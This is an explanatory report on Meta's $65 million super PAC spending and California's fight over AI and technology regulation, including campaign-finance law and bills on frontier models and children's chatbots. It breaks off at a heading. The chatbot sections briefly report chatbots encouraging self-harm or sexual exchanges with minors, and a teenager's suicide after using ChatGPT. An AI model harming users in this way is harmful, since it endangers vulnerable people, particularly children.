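# Meta's California super PAC and the fight over state technology regulation

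## How California makes its laws and regulates campaign money

In 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave $65 million to two political committees that work to elect state politicians who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and the technology industry. One of them, which received $20 million, operates only in California. Both are super PACs, the common name for committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Politico reported the total at the start of February 2026, while legislators in Sacramento, the state capital, were weighing dozens of AI bills. According to the opening of Politico's story, reproduced in AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), the company wanted to counter what it regarded as a flood of burdensome AI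 bills from the states. Meta said it would back candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry" (Route Fifty, 2026). *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) put outside spending on all of California's legislative races in 2022 at $74.2 million. Meta's California committee started with more than a quarter of that amount.

### The Legislature and its calendar

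California's legislature has two houses. Under Article IV of the state constitution (California State Assembly, *Constitution of the State of California*), the Senate has 40 members with four-year terms, half of which begin every two years, and the Assembly has 80 members with two-year terms. Voters therefore filled 100 of the 120 seats in November 2026. Each Assembly member represents about 475,000 residents and each senator nearly a million, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Assembly & Senate*. Candidates cannot meet that many people, so campaigns depend heavily on paid advertising and mail.

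After the 2024 elections, Democrats held majorities of 30 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 19 in the Assembly, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 California legislative session*. Both figures exceed the two-thirds of seats (27 and 54) needed to raise taxes, pass urgency bills and override a veto, which California political reporters call a "supermajority." It grew in November 2026, when Republicans lost about a third of their seats, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *California Dems just super-sized their statehouse supermajority*. Republicans have too few votes to stop or soften a bill on their own, so a company that wants to do either needs support from Democrats.

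Term limits regularly leave legislative seats with no incumbent. According to Ballotpedia's *California State Legislature*, voters first imposed limits in 1990, at six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate, and in 2012 replaced them with a lifetime total of 12 years in either house or both. Candidates for open seats are often little known outside their own city, so outside advertising probably has more effect in those races than in races against a sitting member.

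A legislative session opens on the first Monday in December after a general election and ends at midnight on 30 November two years later. The session that handled the bills of 2025 and 2026 began on 2 December 2024. To become law, a bill must pass a policy committee, a fiscal committee if it would cost the state money, and a vote of the full house, then the same stages in the other house. The table combines the main deadlines in the California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) with the dates of the two elections.

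| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Last day for each house to pass its own bills left over from 2025 |
| 20 February | Last day to introduce bills |
| 29 May | Last day for each house to pass bills introduced there |
| 2 June | Primary election |
| 14 August | Last day for fiscal committees to send bills to the floor |
| 31 August | Last day to pass bills |
| 30 September | Last day for the governor to sign or veto them |
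| 3 November | General election |
| 30 November | Session ends |
| 7 December | New Legislature convenes |

The legislature does much of its work in the last weeks of the session. More than 1,200 bills were still pending on 12 August 2026, according to *Legislative update from Sacramento* (2026) by the lobbying firm Gonsalves & Son. Legislators rewrite bills quickly at that stage, and a bill that has survived since winter can lose its main provision in an afternoon.

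After both houses pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it, or let it become law without a signature, as Capitol Weekly's *How much time does the California governor have to act on bills?* explains. The governor usually has 12 days to act, but has until 30 September for the many bills that arrive at the end of an election-year session. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Democrats hold enough seats to do this, but when the 2025–26 session opened, the Legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades, and by September of an election year its members have left for their final recess. The governor can therefore stop a bill that large majorities in both houses support, which makes the office as valuable to an industry as many legislative seats.

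The calendar also limits how much election money could affect the bills of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat in his last term, had to act on them a month before the general election, and nobody who won a new seat in November could vote on them. Meta's spending could affect those bills only indirectly, through sitting members who planned to run again and knew that the committees had money. Any direct effect would begin with the session that convenes on 7 December 2026.

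### The top-two primary

Most American states hold separate primaries in which each party chooses its nominee. California dropped that system for state and congressional offices after voters approved Proposition 14 in 2010. In its top-two primary, all candidates appear on one ballot, every voter can choose any of them, and the two with the most votes advance to the November general election, regardless of party.

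The two candidates who advance to November can belong to the same party, depending on how many candidates divide each side's vote. Suppose 70 per cent of a district's voters prefer Democrats. If two Democrats run against one Republican and split their side evenly, they get 35 per cent each and the Republican gets 30, so both Democrats advance. If a third Democrat enters and the three split the vote evenly, each gets about 23 per cent. The Republican then finishes first, and the leading Democrat takes the second place and wins easily in November. In that case, the contest among the Democrats in the June primary effectively decides who wins the seat.

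In the 2026 primary for insurance commissioner, a statewide office, two Democrats advanced to the November election, Jane Kim with 27 per cent of the vote and Ben Allen with 19. Five Republicans together took about 37 per cent, but none of them reached 16 per cent.

When two Democrats face each other, party labels don't help voters choose, and the candidates differ instead over taxes, labour, housing or the regulation of business. Republicans and independents still vote, and with no candidate of their own, they may decide the election by choosing the Democrat they dislike less. That gives business groups a reason to spend on the more moderate candidate in places where a Republican could never win. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) found outside money going to two kinds of legislative race: those between a Democrat and a Republican in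 closely divided districts, and those between ideologically different Democrats in safe Democratic districts. Safe districts also appeal to donors concerned with one area of policy because the winner can expect to hold the seat for up to 12 years with little to fear from the other party.

### Contribution limits and independent expenditures

California law caps the money a donor gives to a candidate, which it treats separately from money that somebody else spends on the candidate's behalf. For 2025 and 2026, a person may give a candidate for the Legislature up to $5,900 per election, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*, published by the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that administers and enforces the campaign-finance rules. "Person" includes companies, unions and committees, and affiliated companies count as one donor.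 The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor can give one legislative candidate up to $11,800 over the whole cycle, as Inside Political Law (2025) notes. For candidates for governor, the limit is $39,200 per election. Political parties are exempt from these limits and may give their candidates any amount, but a donor may put no more than $49,000 a year into the party account that funds those gifts.

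An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate, such as on television advertising or mail, that is not coordinated with any candidate's campaign. There is no limit on this spending or on gifts to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. If a committee also gives money to candidates, it may use no more than $9,800 a year from any one donor for those contributions. The FPPC's *June 2026 Primary Election* (2026) records that by 12 February 2026 Michael Seibel had given $1 million to an independent committee supporting Matt Mahan, a Democrat running for governor. That is about 25 times what he could have given Mahan's own campaign for the primary.

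The ban on coordination separates the two categories. If a committee plans an advertisement with the candidate, or runs it at the candidate's request, the law treats the cost as a contribution, and the $5,900 limit applies. An independent committee cannot ask the campaign which message or which week would help most, and it may run advertisements that the candidate would rather not have. But it keeps full control over its message, and it can attack an opponent without the candidate taking part.

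In the 2026 race for Assembly District 67, south-east of Los Angeles, the committee California Leads spent about $1.26 million supporting the Democrat Mark Pulido before the June primary, according to Hews (2026), the publisher of a local newspaper. Most of the committee's money came from Google and Meta. It would have taken 214 donors, each giving the legal maximum of $5,900 for the primary, to put the same amount into Pulido's own campaign account. Pulido had spent about $436,000 from that account since the start of 2025, Voice of OC (2026) reported in May. A company that gave the maximum to one candidate in each of the 100 legislative races of 2026, for both the primary and the general election, would spend $1.18 million, which is less than California Leads spent supporting Pulido before the primary.

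Candidates can also agree to limit their own spending, to $784,000 for an Assembly primary in 2026, in return for the right to buy space for a statement in the voter information that counties mail out. The limit does not apply to outside committees. Johnson and Kimelman calculated that outside spending on legislative races had reached more than $128 million by 29 October 2026, compared with nearly $100 million in 2024.

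### The court rulings behind super PACs

California cannot abolish this arrangement, because it rests on how federal courts read the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts to candidates but struck down limits on independent spending. The justices reasoned that a large gift can be given in exchange for a favour, whereas spending not arranged with the candidate is less useful to the candidate and harder to trade for one. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court ruled five to four that government also may not forbid corporations and unions to spend their own money independently on elections.

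Within months, two federal appeals courts reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, gifts to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt either. The court in Washington, D.C., removed the limits on such gifts in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), and super PACs followed. The appeals court whose territory includes California reached the same result that year in a case about a city limit in Long Beach. In 2012 the Supreme Court overturned Montana's old ban on corporate election spending, making clear that states are not exempt.

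The rulings changed less in California than in many other places because the state already let corporations give directly to candidates, which federal law still forbids in federal races. In California, the rulings mainly prevent residents from choosing a stricter rule. In 2016 the state's voters approved Proposition 59, a nonbinding measure that asked elected officials to work towards overturning *Citizens United*.

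The disagreement is over what counts as corruption. The majority in *Citizens United* limited it to something close to an exchange of money for official acts. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, argued that officeholders also feel indebted to those who spend heavily for them, and that this distorts their judgement even without a bargain. The ban on coordination addresses only the exchange. A legislator who won a seat with $1 million of outside help can look up who paid for it as easily as any reporter can, and so can a colleague who fears the next $1 million will go to an opponent. On the other side, a company that lawmakers propose to regulate has an obvious interest in who those lawmakers are, and unions, doctors and landlords spend in the same way.

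### What donors and committees must disclose

With no limit on the amounts, regulation relies mainly on disclosure. Committees active in California elections file itemised reports of their income and spending with the Secretary of State, who publishes them online. Full reports are due twice a year and again shortly before an election. In the last 90 days before an election, committees must also report any contribution or independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Because of these different timetables, reporters in May 2026 could follow the outside money in District 67 almost day by day, while their figures for the candidates' own accounts stopped at 18 April.

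The FPPC writes the detailed rules, investigates violations and can fine violators up to $5,000 for each one. Another state agency, the Franchise Tax Board, audits campaigns, and some of the FPPC's enforcement cases begin with those audits. Advertisements must name the committee that paid for them and its three largest donors of $50,000 or more.

The names on an advertisement may still not show where the money originally came from, because committees give to one another. The FPPC therefore publishes the ten largest contributors to each committee that has raised at least $1 million and exists mainly to support or oppose one candidate or ballot measure, along with the main donors to those contributors. In the lists for November 2026, the FPPC (2026) included a committee named South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers Supporting Sara Deen for Assembly. It received $100,000 from a committee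 of the California Medical Association, and Meta was among the top donors to the association's committee. A voter who received a mailer from the South Bay committee would have to trace its funding back two steps to find Meta, and still could not tell how much of the $100,000, if any, came from Meta.

A committee that works in several states may report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, instead of election authorities. Political organisations are exempt from federal income tax under section 527 of the US tax code, and those not registered with election authorities disclose their donors and spending to the IRS. In a year without a federal general election, they may file as few as two reports, the second due at the end of January. Meta publicly launched its multi-state committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, in the autumn of 2025 and promised to spend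 tens of millions of dollars. According to TechStory, Politico found the size of Meta's first transfer, $45 million, in IRS filings. Meta had made the transfer in late September 2025, four months before Politico's story.

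## The laws that alarmed the industry, and Meta's case against them

When Meta made that transfer, Governor Newsom had yet to act on several technology bills covering the safety of powerful AI models, chatbots for children, age checks and warning labels on social media. Meta had been arguing with the state government about AI since the summer of 2024, when it opposed a bill that Newsom later vetoed.

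### SB 1047, the safety bill of 2024

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. (SB denotes a bill that begins in the Senate, and AB one that begins in the Assembly.) According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

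Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

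Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent Wiener a five-page letter opposing the bill in June 2024. It was the company's first public attack on state-level AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that nobody had yet settled on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers."

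The second complaint came from Meta's own business. Google and OpenAI kept their strongest models on their own servers, while Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. By August 2024 people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta argued that if the state could hold developers responsible for whatever others did with their models, developers would stop publishing them, and startups would lose free software they use to build their products.

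The bill's text partly supports this. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer still controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off Llama on other people's computers. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" did not enable critical harm, and these included unmodified copies and some versions that others had altered. Responsibility passed to someone else only if they retrained the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A company that publishes a model cannot recall it or watch how strangers use it, so the duty of care would have burdened Meta more than its rivals. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases. That was correct, but Meta's point was that companies might choose to stop releasing models openly.

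Google and more than 130 startup founders also opposed the bill. AI researchers disagreed about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, supported it, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. The Senate had approved it 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it in August.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to judging a model's danger by its size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, while the bill would apply strict standards to a large system even when it performed basic tasks. He also wrote that a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence, particularly if Congress did nothing.

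### SB 53, the law that replaced it

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a working group of experts, which in June 2025 recommended transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener adapted a new bill, SB 53, to those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a way to build public trust while the industry kept growing (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The table compares the vetoed bill with SB 53, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the new law.

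| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework, reviewed every year (large developers only) |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
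| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers," which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, including Meta. Each must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious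 crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Employers may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow the publication or reporting rules, or its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a twentieth of what Meta gave its California committee.

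In the bill's last weeks, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made confidential companies' assessments of models used only internally, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same analysis listed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

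KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Six days earlier, Meta had announced its multi-state committee, the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP). Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* noted that Meta had not openly championed SB 53, and that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), of which Meta is a member, had asked Newsom to veto it. Still, SB 53 lacks the features of SB 1047 that Meta had most reason to fear. It doesn't forbid any release or require a developer to guard against every later use of a published model.

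### Children's chatbots

AB 1064, by Democratic Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user. Meta offers chatbots with invented personalities on its social networks. The bill would have barred companies from making companion chatbots available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Children's safety groups backed the bill, and technology groups lobbied hard against it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

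The dispute was largely about how many chatbots the definition would cover. A companion chatbot had to remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotion-based questions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) argued that nearly all chatbots do the first and third. But a product had to do all three, so CCIA's case depended on the unprompted questions. The association argued that "emotion-based" was undefined, and that a chatbot that merely asked whether the user needed anything might qualify, because a desire is an emotion. A court could easily have read the term more narrowly. CCIA's objection to "foreseeably" was stronger. Developers know that some users will try to get around any safeguard and that some children will claim to be adults, so a cautious company might withdraw its chatbot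 or demand proof of age from everyone.

NetChoice, another trade association that Meta belongs to, also asked for a veto. In the group's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) warned that companies would drop educational and mental-health tools for children. He also argued that a provision on factual accuracy would have made the government a judge of truth, including on matters of faith.

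Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) prints in full, he accepted the argument that the bill was too broad, writing that its restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He described the interactions that the bill addressed as abhorrent and promised to work on another bill in 2026.

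Newsom had already signed a narrower measure, SB 243, by the Democratic senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and to report on them to the state's public health department. With users they know to be minors, companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. A reminder that the chatbot is artificial must appear every three hours, Newsday reported. SB 243 requires specific safeguards, whereas under AB 1064, whether a company could sell a chatbot at all would have depended on what the chatbot might foreseeably do.

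### Age signals, warning labels and a law Meta supported

Meta openly backed one of the major technology bills of 2025. AB 1043, by Democratic Assembly member Buffy Wicks, requires companies that make operating systems to ask for the user's age or birth date when somebody sets up a device. From 2027 the system must tell apps which age bracket the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. App developers must request this information and generally treat it as the main evidence of the user's age, according to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025). The Legislature passed the bill unanimously and Newsom signed it on 13 October, though he asked for changes to suit streaming services and video games.

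*Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, announced Meta's backing for the bill on 9 September. The bill suited Meta because it made the makers of phones and computers, mainly Apple, Google and Microsoft, responsible for collecting users' ages. Meta also took on a duty, because a company whose app receives a signal that a user is 12 can no longer claim not to know the user's age.

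NetChoice asked Newsom to veto the same bill. Lilly argued that even a simple age signal would require companies to collect and store sensitive data, and that the law would amount to censorship. A trade association's letter is therefore weak evidence of what Meta wanted. When a reporter asked about the bills then before Newsom, Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland would not say whether the company opposed any of them, according to a story carried by ArcaMax (2025). She said only that states had proposed many poorly drafted bills.

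Newsom also signed AB 56, another Bauer-Kahan bill, which requires social media platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to show young users a health warning from 2027. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, sponsored the bill with Attorney General Rob Bonta, and its *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) described the labels as the first of their kind. CCIA (2025) predicted that people would click past the warning by the tenth time they saw it. NetChoice argued that the Constitution allows a state to require warnings about carcinogens but not to attach them to lawful speech.

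Newsom vetoed two other bills on NetChoice's list. SB 7 would have regulated employers' use of automated systems to manage and discipline workers, and SB 771 would have made large platforms liable for helping to spread content that violates civil rights law. Of the six bills discussed here that reached him in 2025 over the objections of Meta's trade associations, he signed SB 53, AB 1043 and AB 56 and vetoed the other three. The industry had depended on his vetoes to stop those three, and he would leave office in January 2027.

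### Why the contest moved to the states

The federal government could settle these questions nationally through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. But by the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Wiener cited this inaction when he introduced SB 1047 and again after the veto, when his office complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis." Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) observed that this paralysis had helped technology lobbyists in Washington, but that state legislatures pass bills much more easily.

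In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. A group of small companies supported the idea in a letter for a House hearing. Meraz (2025) and the other founders who signed it wrote that differing laws in 50 states would "break startups," and that a pause would give Congress time to write a national standard. The moratorium contained no such standard, and nothing would have required Congress to write one.

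The Senate tried to save the proposal by tying it to federal broadband money. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected that version too, in a June letter to Senate leaders, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). California House Democrats warned that a moratorium would undo existing protections, including rules on disclosing the data used to train AI and the use of AI to communicate with patients. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Meta announced its California committee eight weeks later.

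President Donald Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the commerce secretary to identify burdensome state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, and his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

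Under the order, the draft statute must leave in place state laws on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms), and on states' own purchase and use of AI. But the order doesn't expressly exempt these laws from the task force's lawsuits.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) welcomed Trump's order but said Congress had to pass a federal framework to make the policy permanent. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator whose California district includes Meta's headquarters, called the attack on state laws reckless in his office's statement, *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025).

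Even if Meta had gotten everything it wanted in Washington, it would still have had reason to try to influence California law. A federal preemption law with the order's exemptions might displace SB 53, but it would probably spare much of SB 243, AB 1043 and AB 56, which protect children. Those three laws most directly govern Meta's social networks and chatbots.

### The patchwork argument

Meta gave slightly different reasons for its two committees. When it launched the California committee in August 2025, a spokesperson said that regulation in Sacramento "could stifle innovation, block AI progress, and put California's technology leadership at risk," according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. In September, Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, told Axios that the other committee, ATEP, was a response to a "growing patchwork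 of inconsistent regulations that threaten homegrown innovation and investments in AI."

The August statement is about how heavy California's rules are, while Rice's is about differences between states. Rice's is the usual patchwork argument that differing rules raise costs and slow innovation, so states should hold back or Congress should set one rule. A strict national law would resolve only Rice's complaint, because the rules would be consistent but still burdensome.

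Companies often illustrate the patchwork of state laws by counting bills. Meta told Axios that states had introduced 1,100 technology proposals in 2025, and the small companies' letter cited more than 600 on AI by May. Most bills never become law, and companies have to comply only with those that do. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, from an association of privacy professionals, noted that attempts at comprehensive state AI laws had struggled against heavy resistance from business. Having lobbyists follow so many bills is a real expense, but the number of bills is a poor measure of what it costs to obey the law.

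#### Evidence on costs and investment

The most specific cost estimate was for SB 7, which the California Chamber of Commerce said would cost the state's businesses between $524 million and $1 billion a year. Lilly repeated that estimate to Newsom. CTA (2025), the trade association for consumer electronics companies, attributed the cost to the staff time needed for appeals against automated decisions, and said that even a small business using software to schedule shifts might have to pay. The Chamber opposed the bill, and its estimate measures the cost of giving workers a right of appeal, which would be about the same under a federal law with that right.

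CCIA's figures for AB 1064 are much weaker. CCIA took forecasts that AI will increase economic output by between 1 and 15 per cent, applied those percentages to California's tax revenue of about $266 billion, and concluded that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year. That would happen only if a bill about children's chatbots deprived California of the main economic gains from AI in every industry.

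In its more modest scenario, companies would move 2,000 AI jobs out of the state, costing it about $44 million a year in tax revenue. The arithmetic is sound, but CCIA gave no evidence that any company would move. AB 1064 would have regulated chatbots offered to children in California, so a company that moved its engineers to Texas would still have had to follow the same rules to keep those users.

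Wiener answered such warnings by pointing to California's 2018 privacy law. He told startup founders in 2024 that technology companies had said everyone would leave if it passed, and "that did not happen." The industry's size in later years is consistent with his account. A business-backed study cited by Fox Business found that technology contributed nearly $1 trillion to the state's economy in 2022, or 30 per cent of the total, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But nobody can observe how large the industry would have grown without the law, and companies can cut investment without moving.

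They can also withhold products. In a letter against SB 1047 published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, wrote that Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation. This is better evidence than the relocation scenarios because a company actually did it, and people lost access to a product. But the decision was Meta's own, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to make such decisions publicly.

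SB 53 probably adds little cost for the companies it covers. The Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can include the required information in the technical documents it releases with a model. The heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which excludes the startups often cited in the patchwork argument. SB 243 has no such threshold, so the concern about small companies is stronger for that law.

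#### Which laws actually conflict

Two state laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other. More often they differ in strictness, and a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on frontier models in December 2025, with changes to bring it closer to California's SB 53. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, except in emergencies for which California requires a report within 24 hours. New York's companion-chatbot law requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person, and California requires reminders at the same interval for minors.

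Warning labels are harder to combine. Colorado passed its own law on notices for young social media users, which NetChoice was challenging in court, and the timing and content of its notices differ from California's. A platform can show each user the notice for their state, but it has to build and maintain both versions.

State laws differ most on age checks. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that make app stores verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. California's AB 1043 relies on the age that somebody enters when setting up the device and doesn't require consent for each download. Apple and Google therefore have to plan for different systems in different states, and most of the cost of reconciling them falls on companies other than Meta. Pluribus News' *Google, Meta back California's Digital Age Assurance Act* reported that Meta had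 supported both the app-store laws in the other three states and California's alternative.

#### What supporters of state rules reply

Supporters of state laws mostly accept that a good national standard would be better, but they object to having no rules while they wait for Congress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed SB 53 while calling federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork." Newsom described the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 also prepares for federal rules on incident reporting. If those rules are at least as strict as California's, state officials may designate them, and a developer that follows them then satisfies the state's reporting rules.

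To counter the claim that regulation holds technology back, California House Democrats cited *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, an article by the law professor Anu Bradford. Bradford argues that Europe trails the United States in technology because of factors such as weaker capital markets and harsher bankruptcy rules, not because of strict digital laws. She also argues that Europe is behind because it still lacks a fully unified digital market, which gives some support to Rice's complaint about inconsistency, but much less to the claim that regulation in Sacramento stifles innovation.

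Leaving the matter to the states also raises a democratic objection. If companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, California's legislators in effect make policy for people in Texas and Ohio, who cannot vote them out. Preemption by Congress would answer that objection, but Meta's committees work through state elections. If inconsistency between state laws were the main problem, Meta could also ask each state to copy a law it finds tolerable, much as New York moved towards SB 53. Electing opponents of strict regulation makes more sense if the main problem is the burden of the rules.

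## The bills before Sacramento in 2026 and what became of them

When Politico reported Meta's $65 million at the start of February 2026, California's legislators were a little over halfway through their two-year session. They had considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI that session, according to a CalMatters count in *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions had promised about two dozen AI bills. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) noted that legislators had held several bills over from the previous year, so some of the pending bills were older than Meta's committees. Two bills on auditing AI systems dated from February 2025, six months before Meta announced its California committee.

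Newsom had until the end of September 2026 to decide on 1,160 bills on all subjects, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). In 2025 he had vetoed technology bills on children's chatbots (AB 1064), the automated management of workers (SB 7) and data centres' water use, but in September 2026 he signed legislation on all three subjects. Political reporters widely expected him to run for president. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had told Newsom his handling of their AI bills would affect their support for a campaign.

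### From rival ballot measures to a chatbot law

After the veto of AB 1064, its supporters turned to the voters. Within weeks, Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative to restore the bill's protections. Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot by petition, and if it passes, the Legislature usually cannot change it unless the measure allows it or voters agree. An unfavorable ballot measure is therefore harder for a company to get changed than an unfavorable bill.

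OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded with its own initiative. When voters approve two conflicting measures, the provisions with more votes prevail, so a measure can pass and still be overridden by a competing one. In January 2026 the two organisations dropped their separate drafts and announced a compromise, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

Other children's groups objected. Some had received emails that invited them to support the measure without mentioning OpenAI's part in it. Several signed an open letter arguing that the compromise would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age verification. Common Sense Media met with its critics in February. The backers then put the measure on hold and took their proposals to the Legislature.

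To support the negotiations, they formed a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to it and was still its only funder in April. When the coalition asked children's groups to endorse its policy priorities in March, some again learned only later how large OpenAI's role was, and at least two withdrew. OpenAI's pledge, which went towards a single policy, was half of what Meta had given its California committee to elect candidates.

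Newsom signed SB 1119, a bill on minors' use of companion chatbots, on 10 September 2026. It requires companies that operate these chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue the company, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

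SB 1119 appears to be the chatbot law that CalMatters described on the day Newsom signed it. That law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It requires companies to limit the time minors spend with chatbots, provide mental health resources inside the product and write safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, co-wrote the law.

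The 2026 law regulates how a company runs a chatbot that minors use, whereas AB 1064 could have kept minors from using companion chatbots altogether. OpenAI supported the 2026 law, praising its combination of protections and "continued access to useful AI tools."

The right to sue may be the most expensive part for Meta, because any family that can show harm from a violation can bring its own case, while a state attorney general brings a few large ones. The alerts could also be hard to send. An operator needs to know that a user is a minor and how to reach a parent, and it may know neither when a teenager opens an account alone.

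### Social media for children under 16

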